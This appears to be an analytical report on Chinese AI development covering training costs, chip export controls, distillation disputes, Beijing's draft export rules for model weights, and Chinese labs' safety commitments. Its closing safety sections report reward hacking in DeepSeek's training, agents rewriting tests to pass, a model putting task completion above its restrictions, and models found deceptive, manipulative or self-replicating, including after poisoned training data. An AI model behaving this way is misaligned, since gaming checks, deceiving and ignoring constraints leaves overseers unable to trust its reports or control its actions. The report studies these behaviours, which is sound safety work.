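
The usual estimate of training work is six operations for each active parameter and each token. Two of them produce the model's prediction, and four work out how to adjust the parameters. For V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. DeepSeek counted the work in GPU-hours, each of which is one chip running for an hour. It used 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 to extend the length of text V3 can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the cost comes to

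2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

The two results imply that each H800 averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of its rated 16-bit speed and a sixth of its 8-bit speed. A well-run cluster can reach that speed, so the reported hours can be explained without a hidden stock of chips. Pre-training took less than two months on 2,048 H800s.

DeepSeek stated that the figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the cluster. Many readers nonetheless took it for the full cost of developing the model.

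R1 started from V3's base model, so its cost is added to V3's. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours on a trial version called R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1, plus 5,000 GPU-hours to prepare data. That makes about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $0.29 million at the same price, and brings the total for both models to about $5.9 million. That total again excludes experiments, such as those on the A100s.

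### DeepSeek-V4 and its successors

DeepSeek's need for computing has grown despite its efficiency gains. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same formula, this took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. At V3's pace, training V4 Pro on the old cluster of 2,048 H800s would have taken more than five months and cost about $16 million.

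The newest savings are mostly in handling long texts. At a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of the computing per token and 10% of the attention memory that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. It also stores most of its experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers. These changes help a company short of chips serve AI agents, which work through very long records of their own actions. DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the best models in reasoning by three to six months, while CAISI found a gap of eight months.

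DeepSeek's hardware is also changing. DeepSeek tested a central part of V4's software on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei said its chips did some of V4's training, according to The Straits Times. Neither statement gives Ascend's share of the work. In September, 快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that DeepSeek was training a model with 2 trillion parameters, planned one with 8 trillion, and wanted to rely on Chinese chips for future training. DeepSeek has not confirmed the report.

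### Training and serving on Chinese chips

Serving a finished model to users is much easier than training one. DeepSeek processed V3 users' prompts on groups of 32 chips, and a fault in one group need not affect the others. Training V3 required 2,048 chips to work in step for weeks, and a single fault in such a run can stop or corrupt all of it. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, June 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at serving models but were still struggling with training.

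Zhipu already serves its models on Chinese chips, but its clearest example of training on Huawei's Ascend chips is GLM-Image, an image generator from January 2026. Zhipu says it trained the model entirely on Huawei hardware. GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence that Zhipu could train a flagship language model on Ascend. Some press accounts claimed that Zhipu had also trained GLM-5 on Ascend, but Zhipu's technical report describes how to run the model on Chinese chips.

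The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips, but that after persistent technical problems it returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for serving.

The strongest evidence that Huawei's Ascend chips can train large models is Huawei's own openPangu-2.0-Pro. The model has 18 billion active parameters and was trained on about 34 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek's V3. Ascend can therefore support a training run as large as V3's, at least when Huawei does the training itself. But Huawei published the model 19 months after V3, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro needed more than two and a half times as much compute as openPangu-2.0-Pro.

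Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 system, announced in September 2025 for delivery in late 2026, connects 8,192 Ascend chips and is supposed to perform 8 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second. The system has about twice the rated speed of V3's cluster but uses four times as many chips, so each new Ascend chip is about half as fast as an H800. 快科技's estimate that a large training run would need about as many Ascend 950s as H200s therefore looks too favourable to Huawei.

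Switching away from Nvidia also takes a lot of engineering. Most AI software depends on Nvidia's programming tools, and DeepSeek had written some of V3's instructions in a low-level language that works only on Nvidia's chips. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released support for Huawei's Ascend chips in six of its basic software tools, according to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026). One of them, TileLang, lets engineers describe a calculation once and translate it for different chips, but they still have to tune each version and check that its results match. DeepInfer, which followed in December, is for serving V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Nobody has published what this work cost, but it occupies engineers who could otherwise be improving models.

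### Computing rented abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them in other countries. The 2023 rules covered exports to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but did not clearly cover a Malaysian data centre that bought its own chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that US officials had advised that computing services were not subject to export controls. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*, citing TechCrunch, reports that leading Chinese labs gained access to Blackwell chips outside China.

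A rule issued by the Commerce Department on November 16, 2026 targets Chinese companies' remote access to US AI chips abroad. Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s or H200s. R1's 512 chips would have been under the limit and V3's 2,048 well over it. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer cannot get around the limit by splitting the work between them.

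The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. Data centres with large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil now generally need a licence. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the department claims that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. WilmerHale's lawyers question whether the department has the legal authority to regulate a service, since it had urged Congress to pass a law for that purpose.

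Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*). The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue the next year (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). Even $44 billion is more than four times what Nvidia's licensed sales to China would total in a year at the latest quarterly rate. If the forecast is roughly right, renting abroad had become a far larger source of computing than legal imports. Nvidia expects other buyers to take the chips.

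### Smuggled chips

US prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper proposing a way to track chips, describes two. In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with shipping Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, over servers worth more than $300 million that allegedly took the same route with false paperwork. By one estimate, $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025.

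These cases are good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but they do not show that a frontier developer trained on the smuggled chips. US officials have claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot used Blackwell chips. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting training on Blackwell. But such patterns could at most identify the type of chip, not whether a developer used smuggled chips in China or rented them in Malaysia. Many lawyers considered such renting legal at the time.

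### Training on the outputs of US models

The best documented accusation of distillation comes from Anthropic, which does not offer its Claude models in China. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

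Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and patterns of use, and that other companies had seen similar activity. The requests were numerous, repetitive and concentrated on particular skills. Some prompted Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, which produces useful training material. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*.

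OpenAI made similar allegations about DeepSeek that month in a memo to a congressional committee, and in September it accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

DeepSeek has said that it did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI. This does not rule out accidental use, because many of ChatGPT's answers are on the web. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers responded to US accusations about Kimi K3 by pointing to a lack of evidence and to the model's own technical innovations. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless and accused Washington of double standards because US companies also use distillation, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). However, US companies mostly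 distill their own models, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on answers from R1, while the dispute is about using a competitor's model in violation of its terms.

Anthropic's evidence, if accurate, shows that the exchanges took place, but not how much they improved any model. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges was 10,000 tokens long, they would total 1.5 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of V4 Pro's training data. That is too little to replace pre-training, which takes almost all the computing. It could still help in post-training, where a few good examples can improve a model a great deal.

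Anthropic also argued that the campaigns justify chip controls, since a company needs advanced chips to use distilled data at scale (Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*). The arithmetic supports the claim that distillation cannot replace chips. But companies with limited computing power gain the most from distillation, so the controls also make it more attractive. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and has long supported the controls.

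### Delay or substitution

Supporters of the controls say they slow China down, and the evidence from 2026 mostly supports this. Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". Prices of Nvidia servers in China rose sharply that year, and Lin Junyang had complained that serving customers left Alibaba too few chips for research. Efficient methods don't remove the disadvantage, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and US companies can apply them to far more chips. The number of months the controls add to the US lead is harder to estimate, because US companies also started earlier and had more money.

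Critics argue that the controls sped up the development of Chinese chips. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned in April 2026 that it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei's chips first. DeepSeek's Ascend software and Zhipu's 100,000 Chinese chips show that the switch to domestic hardware is well under way for serving models, but training runs on that hardware have barely reached the scale of V3. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027.

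The two claims are compatible, since a control can slow developers now and also give them a reason to build up a domestic supplier for later. Washington acted on the second claim when it approved H200 exports to China. Officials hoped that access to Nvidia's older chips would slow China's push for chip independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

China's response suggests that this came too late. Beijing considered requiring companies that imported H200s to buy Chinese chips as well, then withheld approval for large imports. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, enough for almost 300 clusters the size of V3's. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Part of the shortage was therefore Beijing's own choice, and lifting the US controls alone would not have ended it.

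## The spread of open-weight models and the draft export rules

Publishing a model's weights is one way around a shortage of chips, because the people who download the model run it on their own. Chinese developers have reached far more users abroad this way than they could have served themselves. In October 2026, however, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed rules that would treat the weights of the best models as a controlled export.

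### Measures of foreign use

Most figures on open-weight models come from Hugging Face, a US website where developers publish them. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of its downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than US developers' 15.8%. But downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. A company can add thousands of downloads if its servers fetch a model every time they restart, or just one if it keeps a single copy, even if it serves a million customers. Students and automated tests also account for many downloads of small models.

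Another measure is the number of derivatives, the models that people make by compressing an existing model or training it further. Chinese models were the basis of 63% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Alibaba put the total number of Qwen derivatives at more than 170,000 that month. These figures show which models developers like to work with, but many derivatives are experiments that hardly anyone uses.

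A study by the model marketplace OpenRouter and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open-weight models processed about 13% of OpenRouter's tokens over the year to November 2025, and nearly 30% in some weeks. A year later, a single DeepSeek model accounted for 27% of the weekly total. These figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and companies that run Chinese models on their own machines. OpenRouter also sends some requests to the developers' own servers in China, so its figures reflect demand for the models but not necessarily for the weights.

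Several well-known users of Chinese open-weight models are US companies. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen. Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in March 2026 and acknowledged this only after a user noticed the name in the software's traffic. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, based a 2025 version of its model for Southeast Asian languages on Qwen, after using models from Meta and Google. This list probably misses many users, since a company may see no advantage in telling customers that it builds on a Chinese model.

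Foreign governments have mostly restricted Chinese chatbots and online services rather than model weights. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, and Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices days later. The Czech government barred public bodies from using DeepSeek's services that July, but its cybersecurity agency exempted models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers.

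### Why companies publish weights and Beijing approves

Publishing weights is an inexpensive way for developers to become known, and it also helps them hire. Liang Wenfeng told the business site 36Kr in July 2024 that giving work away earned its creators respect and attracted talent, and that closed technology gave only a temporary advantage.

Foreign hosts also supply computing power that the developers lack. A US cloud company can run GLM or Kimi on chips that Zhipu or Moonshot could not legally buy. The developer earns nothing from this under a permissive licence, which may be why Moonshot requires larger businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement. Open weights also attract customers who would not send their data to a server in China.

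These reasons weaken as a company grows. Alibaba, which already has customers and a cloud business, has kept most of its flagship weights private.

The government probably approves of open models because they spread Chinese technology abroad at little public cost and let Chinese developers learn from one another while chips are scarce. In his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Yuyuan Tantian also argues that publishing weights helps safety, because testing a model takes far less computing than training it, so many more institutes and governments can look for dangers. They can, but if they find one, the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

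### The talks of June and July 2026

Officials were discussing limits on open models around the time of Xi's speech. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July 8, describes meetings over the previous month between MOFCOM, the NDRC and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. They discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, though the limits might apply only to future models. According to one source, officials also discussed making any leak of AI technology a national security offence. Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that MOFCOM had raised foreign downloads of weights with Alibaba and ByteDance.

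Two of Reuters' sources said the authorities worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is good at finding software flaws, against China. In June the US government had itself barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models, though it later lifted the order for one of them.

A round table of Chinese legal experts had already proposed a tiered system in May, according to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Basic open-source tools would need only a filing, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The system would either bar developers from publishing the most sensitive frontier models or let them offer those models only within China.

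### The 23 AI technologies

MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the draft on October 16, 2026, as Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 entries to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Twelve concern solar power, five biomedicine and 23 AI. Six of the AI entries are bans and 17 are licence requirements, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

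Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) goes through the annex, which contains the technical thresholds. The bans cover:

- software that writes malicious code and changes it to escape detection, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
- models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law
- high-performance agents for sensitive uses such as defence
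- certain systems for checking whether media are authentic, used to manage the risks of sending Chinese network data abroad

Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of very capable models, some agent technology, tools for finding software vulnerabilities, AI chip designs, and methods for connecting more than 10,000 AI chips. Several less prominent entries in the draft cover voice recognition, translation and hidden messages in images.

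The draft's thresholds for agents may matter as much as those for models. According to 南风窗's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), a magazine article on the draft, one agent threshold covers technology that can break a task into at least 20 steps and complete at least 90% of them, if it also divides the task accurately enough. Others apply to systems that coordinate 60 agents or choose among 200 outside tools. The article suggests that agent software from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu could be covered. A developer might therefore need a licence for its agent software even if the underlying model is too small to need one.

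### The tests for large models

A model's core technology needs an export licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights, source code and architecture. Jincheng Tongda & Neal also include important checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) and methods for making training and use more efficient.

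The computing threshold is very high for Chinese developers. Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual formula it would reach the threshold after

10²⁶ / (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion tokens

which is about five times as much text as DeepSeek or Huawei used for their newest documented models. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set the same threshold for model weights and also exempted published ones. For now, the other two conditions are likely to decide most Chinese cases.

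The ranking condition is the vaguest. The Straits Times mentions performance, usage and safety as measures. A ranking also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model, so a developer could need a licence one month and not the next.

A separate entry requires a licence for models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The Straits Times describes this as a condition that applies in addition to the size or ranking test. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats it as a separate entry, and Yuyuan Tantian states that the data entries apply to models of any size. This second reading is more convincing because the law firm examines the entries individually. It also makes the rules much broader, since even a small model could need a licence.

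Exceptions cover important data that anyone can lawfully obtain, and models for which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data. For the second exception, the developer must also take security measures, the model must not reproduce the important data in its answers, and that data must not have substantially improved research on core technologies in its field.

### Online access and open releases

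In a Q&A on the draft, reprinted by IT之家, MOFCOM explains that the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but not the technology.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online access through a programming interface, app or website | No licence needed |
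| A lightweight version on the user's own device | No licence needed |
| Weights on the developer's own servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Weights given to a particular foreign customer or cloud company | Export, normally with a full licence |
| Publication of new weights as open source | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Weights that are already public | Not covered |

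The ministry says automatic licences will essentially allow companies to export as soon as they file. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) confirms that these licences will be available for future open-source releases. The licences apply only to restricted technologies, so a developer could not use one to publish a model trained on core data.

Nobody has yet defined which releases count as open source for this purpose. A strict definition would exclude most Chinese open-weight models.

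The distinction between online access and delivered weights could also complicate partnerships. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam (2026) cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who expects compliance work to delay or prevent agreements with global cloud companies. A foreign cloud company can host public weights without involving the developer, but it may want early access to a new model or help running it.

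### The tests applied to three models

The table compares three models whose weights were already public when the draft appeared.

| Test | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion parameters | Met | Not met (1.6 trillion) | Not met (35 billion) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Unclear | Not met (about 10²⁵) | Not met |
| World top ten | Probably met | Probably met | Unclear |
| Important data | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

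Kimi K3's size alone brings it under the draft controls, but its public weights should be exempt because the draft excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. However, when a foreign cloud company signs the separate agreement under Moonshot's commercial conditions, Moonshot is licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, which is the kind of transaction the government wants to know about. The published documents do not make clear whether the exemption covers such an agreement.

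DeepSeek V4 Pro is below both numerical thresholds. 南风窗 places it in the world's top ten but considers it exempt because DeepSeek published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. That is probably right for the weights, but DeepSeek has not published all of its training software and saved checkpoints, so it might still need a licence to give the unpublished material to a foreign partner.

The small Qwen model would need a licence only in unusual circumstances. It uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so even training on 100 trillion tokens would have used less than 2% of the compute threshold. The rules could in theory still cover it through a usage ranking, because small Qwen models are downloaded so often, or because its training set contains important data. Alibaba has not published the training set, so outsiders cannot check. Even if the rules did cover the model, the exemption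 for public weights should protect this version, and only a successor would need a licence.

The exemption does not apply to closed models, so in this respect the draft is easier on companies that publish their weights. Ernie 5.0 and Qwen4-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, so Baidu and Alibaba would need a licence before giving either model to a foreign customer.

### The registration duty already in force

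From the day the announcement appeared until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with MOFCOM before they export any of the listed technologies. The requirement also covers exports they had begun but not finished by October 16.

A company must register when it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses technology in China for foreign use, or comes under foreign ownership or control. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. The company gives details of itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal. It must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

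The form suits a contract between two companies better than a public release, which has no particular recipient and often no price. But an open licence lets people abroad use the technology, so a cautious developer would register.

Yuyuan Tantian reported on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and then released models as open source and licensed them abroad. Registration is only a duty to report, although the Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) describes it as approval. Yuyuan Tantian did not name the models, so it is unclear whether any of them met the thresholds. The cases show that a company could complete the procedure within six days of the announcement, but not how officials would treat a more powerful model under the final rules.

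### Gradual closing or tiered control

The comment period ended on November 15, and there was no sign of a final catalogue by early December 2026. The previous two revisions took about twelve months and six months from draft to final text. At that pace, the new catalogue would arrive between spring and autumn 2027.

The 2-trillion-parameter threshold lends some support to the view that China will gradually close its best models. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so most future flagships may need a licence. Once every release goes through MOFCOM, officials can start refusing the automatic licence without writing a new law. The July reports also show that officials had considered limits on open models.

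Beijing has since extended export controls to robotics. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) reports new licence requirements from December 29 for some advanced robots. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg, the newspaper's source, that China "is systematically identifying and controlling technologies" in which its companies play a key role.

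The other forecast is that open release will continue under tiered control, with simple filing for most models and close scrutiny of a few. The October draft is much milder than the round table's proposal, since it creates no general ban on publishing frontier weights. According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials revised some thresholds after consulting companies and kept adjusting them as the technology developed. MOFCOM also promises to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, which could allow the thresholds to rise as models grow. Xinhua reports that the ministry also promised further support for technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set out to create in 2025. Beijing would find it hard to keep that promise if it stopped the open release of China's best models.

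Tiered control looks more likely in the near term, because the government wrote its support for open source into the draft and companies kept publishing weights after it appeared. The bans on malicious code suggest that scrutiny might become strict for models with exceptional hacking skills. Such a model could fall under the entries for vulnerability discovery or malicious code whatever its size, and some developers have already reduced these skills before release. Officials could also discourage publication through window guidance, in which case outsiders would see only that a company had kept its weights private.

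## The safety commitments of 2024 and what the signatories have done

Chinese developers have also made voluntary promises about frontier risk, the risk of severe harm from highly capable models. Such harm could come from help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or from loss of human control. The CAC's registration tests do not cover these dangers. No regulator enforces the promises, so outsiders can judge them only by what the companies publish and do.

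### The promises made in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul organised by Britain and South Korea. The UK government named Zhipu as the Chinese participant. In February 2025 it added more companies, including the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI, to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

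Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* and MLex (2025) describe the main duties. The companies promised to:

- assess the risks of their models at every stage of development and use
- set thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable
- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not
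- set up internal structures that make someone accountable, and keep investing in safety tests
- publish a safety framework that explains all this, ideally before the Paris AI summit of February 2025

The thresholds are the most demanding part of the commitments. A company could decide, for example, that it will not release a model that lets an untrained person carry out a key step in making a biological weapon. It then has to test for that ability and act on the result. A company that tests without a threshold can call any result acceptable.

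### The Chinese versions

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published its own safety commitments in December 2024. The alliance is part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so the pledge had an official sponsor. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, and that the text closely mirrors the Seoul commitments. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, disclose their safety measures and study frontier risks.

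In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association reissued these commitments with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, which had signed in December, did not sign the new version. The reason is unclear, and its absence did not cancel its earlier commitment.

The association could hardly have checked whether companies kept their commitments. It is a network of existing institutions, centred on Tsinghua University, that mainly represents China in international discussions. When AI Frontiers described it in 2025, it had no dedicated staff or budget.

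Thirteen companies signed another set of commitments in February 2026, this time on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Concordia AI is an AI safety and governance research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

### The record of six signatories

In 2025 AI Frontiers concluded that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. It also called compliance elsewhere patchy. Several Chinese companies have since taken relevant steps.

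| Company | Commitment | Steps on the public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Seoul, May 2024 | Limited GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber abilities to vetted researchers |
| MiniMax | Seoul, by February 2025 | None known, apart from outsiders' tests of its models |
| 01.AI | Seoul, by February 2025 | None known; it gave up training very large models in early 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Chinese industry, December 2024 | Published safety tests of R1 and research on flawed reward signals |
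| Alibaba | Chinese industry, December 2024 | Published models that filter harmful content |
| Tencent | Chinese industry, December 2024 | Reduced Hy4's hacking skills and promised system cards |

None of the six is known to have published risk thresholds. Zhipu and Tencent came closest to fulfilling the purpose of the commitments, because both changed what the public could get from a model. But outsiders cannot tell what test result led to these decisions, or what result would have made either company withhold the model altogether.

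The commitment to test is easier to meet on paper, because every company with a public chatbot in China could count its CAC registration tests toward it. The commitment to have a safety team has the same weakness, since an existing compliance department may satisfy it.

### Developers' research on flawed rewards and filters

Much of DeepSeek's published safety work concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scoring has a flaw, training also teaches the model to exploit it.

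DeepSeek reported in its paper on R1 that its engineers used a second model to score how helpful R1's answers were. As training continued, these scores kept rising while R1's results on programming problems got worse. The engineers therefore used such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage. For mathematics and code, they relied on rule-based checks, such as whether an answer was correct or a program passed its tests.

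Agents make the problem harder because they can change their surroundings. An agent rewarded for passing a software test might rewrite the test instead of repairing the program. An October 2026 issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's work on reducing this behaviour.

The problem does not seem to be solved. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, assessed version 4.1 of DeepSeek's model and found large improvements over earlier versions and results close to those of leading closed models in several areas. However, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, the model sometimes put finishing a task ahead of the restrictions on how it could do it. Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, concludes that developers also need to monitor models while they are running. His company has a commercial interest in that view, but the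 behaviour he describes would be expected from a model trained on flawed rewards.

Alibaba's best-known safety release is Qwen3Guard, a set of small models that label prompts and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe. The Qwen team published it in September 2025. Its categories include violence, self-harm, personal information and politically sensitive topics. The models help a company keep a chatbot within Chinese content rules, but they cannot test whether the underlying model could plan a cyberattack.

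### ByteDance's new department

In October 2026, ByteDance's research group, Seed, announced in an internal email a safety department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. "Alignment" means making a model behave as people intend, and "preparedness" means getting ready for severe risks before a model can cause them. The department's head, Yan Lin, reports directly to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, the department took over Seed's Responsible AI team and some of the staff who worked on chat models.

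The new department at ByteDance's Seed will write rules for how models should behave, test the models, train them to follow the rules and monitor them in use. It will also work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which Chinese developers have seldom addressed in public. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) relays a claim by The Paper that Seed is the first frontier lab in China with such a department. If the claim is true, neither DeepSeek nor Zhipu had one by then, though both may have safety researchers in other teams.

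Seed is recruiting ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, for the department and has promised it computing power comparable to that of the teams building frontier models, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. Ten people would be about 1% of Seed's research and engineering staff, although the number who transferred from other teams is not public. The promised computing power may matter more, but ByteDance has not published an amount that outsiders could check.

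ByteDance had already set up another department with "safety" in its name in August. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes work that is mainly finding, cleaning and generating training data. The August department is not evidence that ByteDance was preparing for catastrophic risks, although better data can make a model safer.

DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do not publish comparable staffing figures. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre, notes, however, that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Zhipu's Tang Jie have publicly emphasised safety evaluation when discussing artificial general intelligence.

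### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and tests

The Shanghai AI Laboratory did not sign the Seoul commitments, but it has done what the signatories promised to do. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a risk management framework that sets a yellow line and a red line for each type of risk. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, while one that crosses the red line should not be developed or deployed further until the danger has been dealt with.

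The laboratory published test results for Chinese and foreign models at the same time. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. The testers could not rule out that most models had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. No model crossed it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research.

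*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version of the tests, covering 13 models available by the end of January 2026. Eight are Chinese, from Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and Tencent, but none is from DeepSeek. The other five come from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

To test the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, the researchers gave each one small hacking puzzles and whole simulated systems to break into, in 32 environments. The models quickly solved easy and medium puzzles but failed those that required long planning or difficult analysis of compiled code. They often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at finding their own mistakes. That result is probably out of date, given how GLM-5.2, a newer model, performed in AISI's cyber tests in July.

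Liu and colleagues also tested how easily models become dishonest. When they mixed 1% to 5% flawed material into a model's training data, the model began to deceive people on unrelated subjects as well. A developer could therefore cause this accidentally by failing to clean its data.

Some agents store memories and build their own tools as they work. The researchers found that these agents picked up unsafe shortcuts from what they had stored and built, and reused dangerous tools. Reminding them to be safe helped only superficially. But agents that spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not become noticeably less safe.

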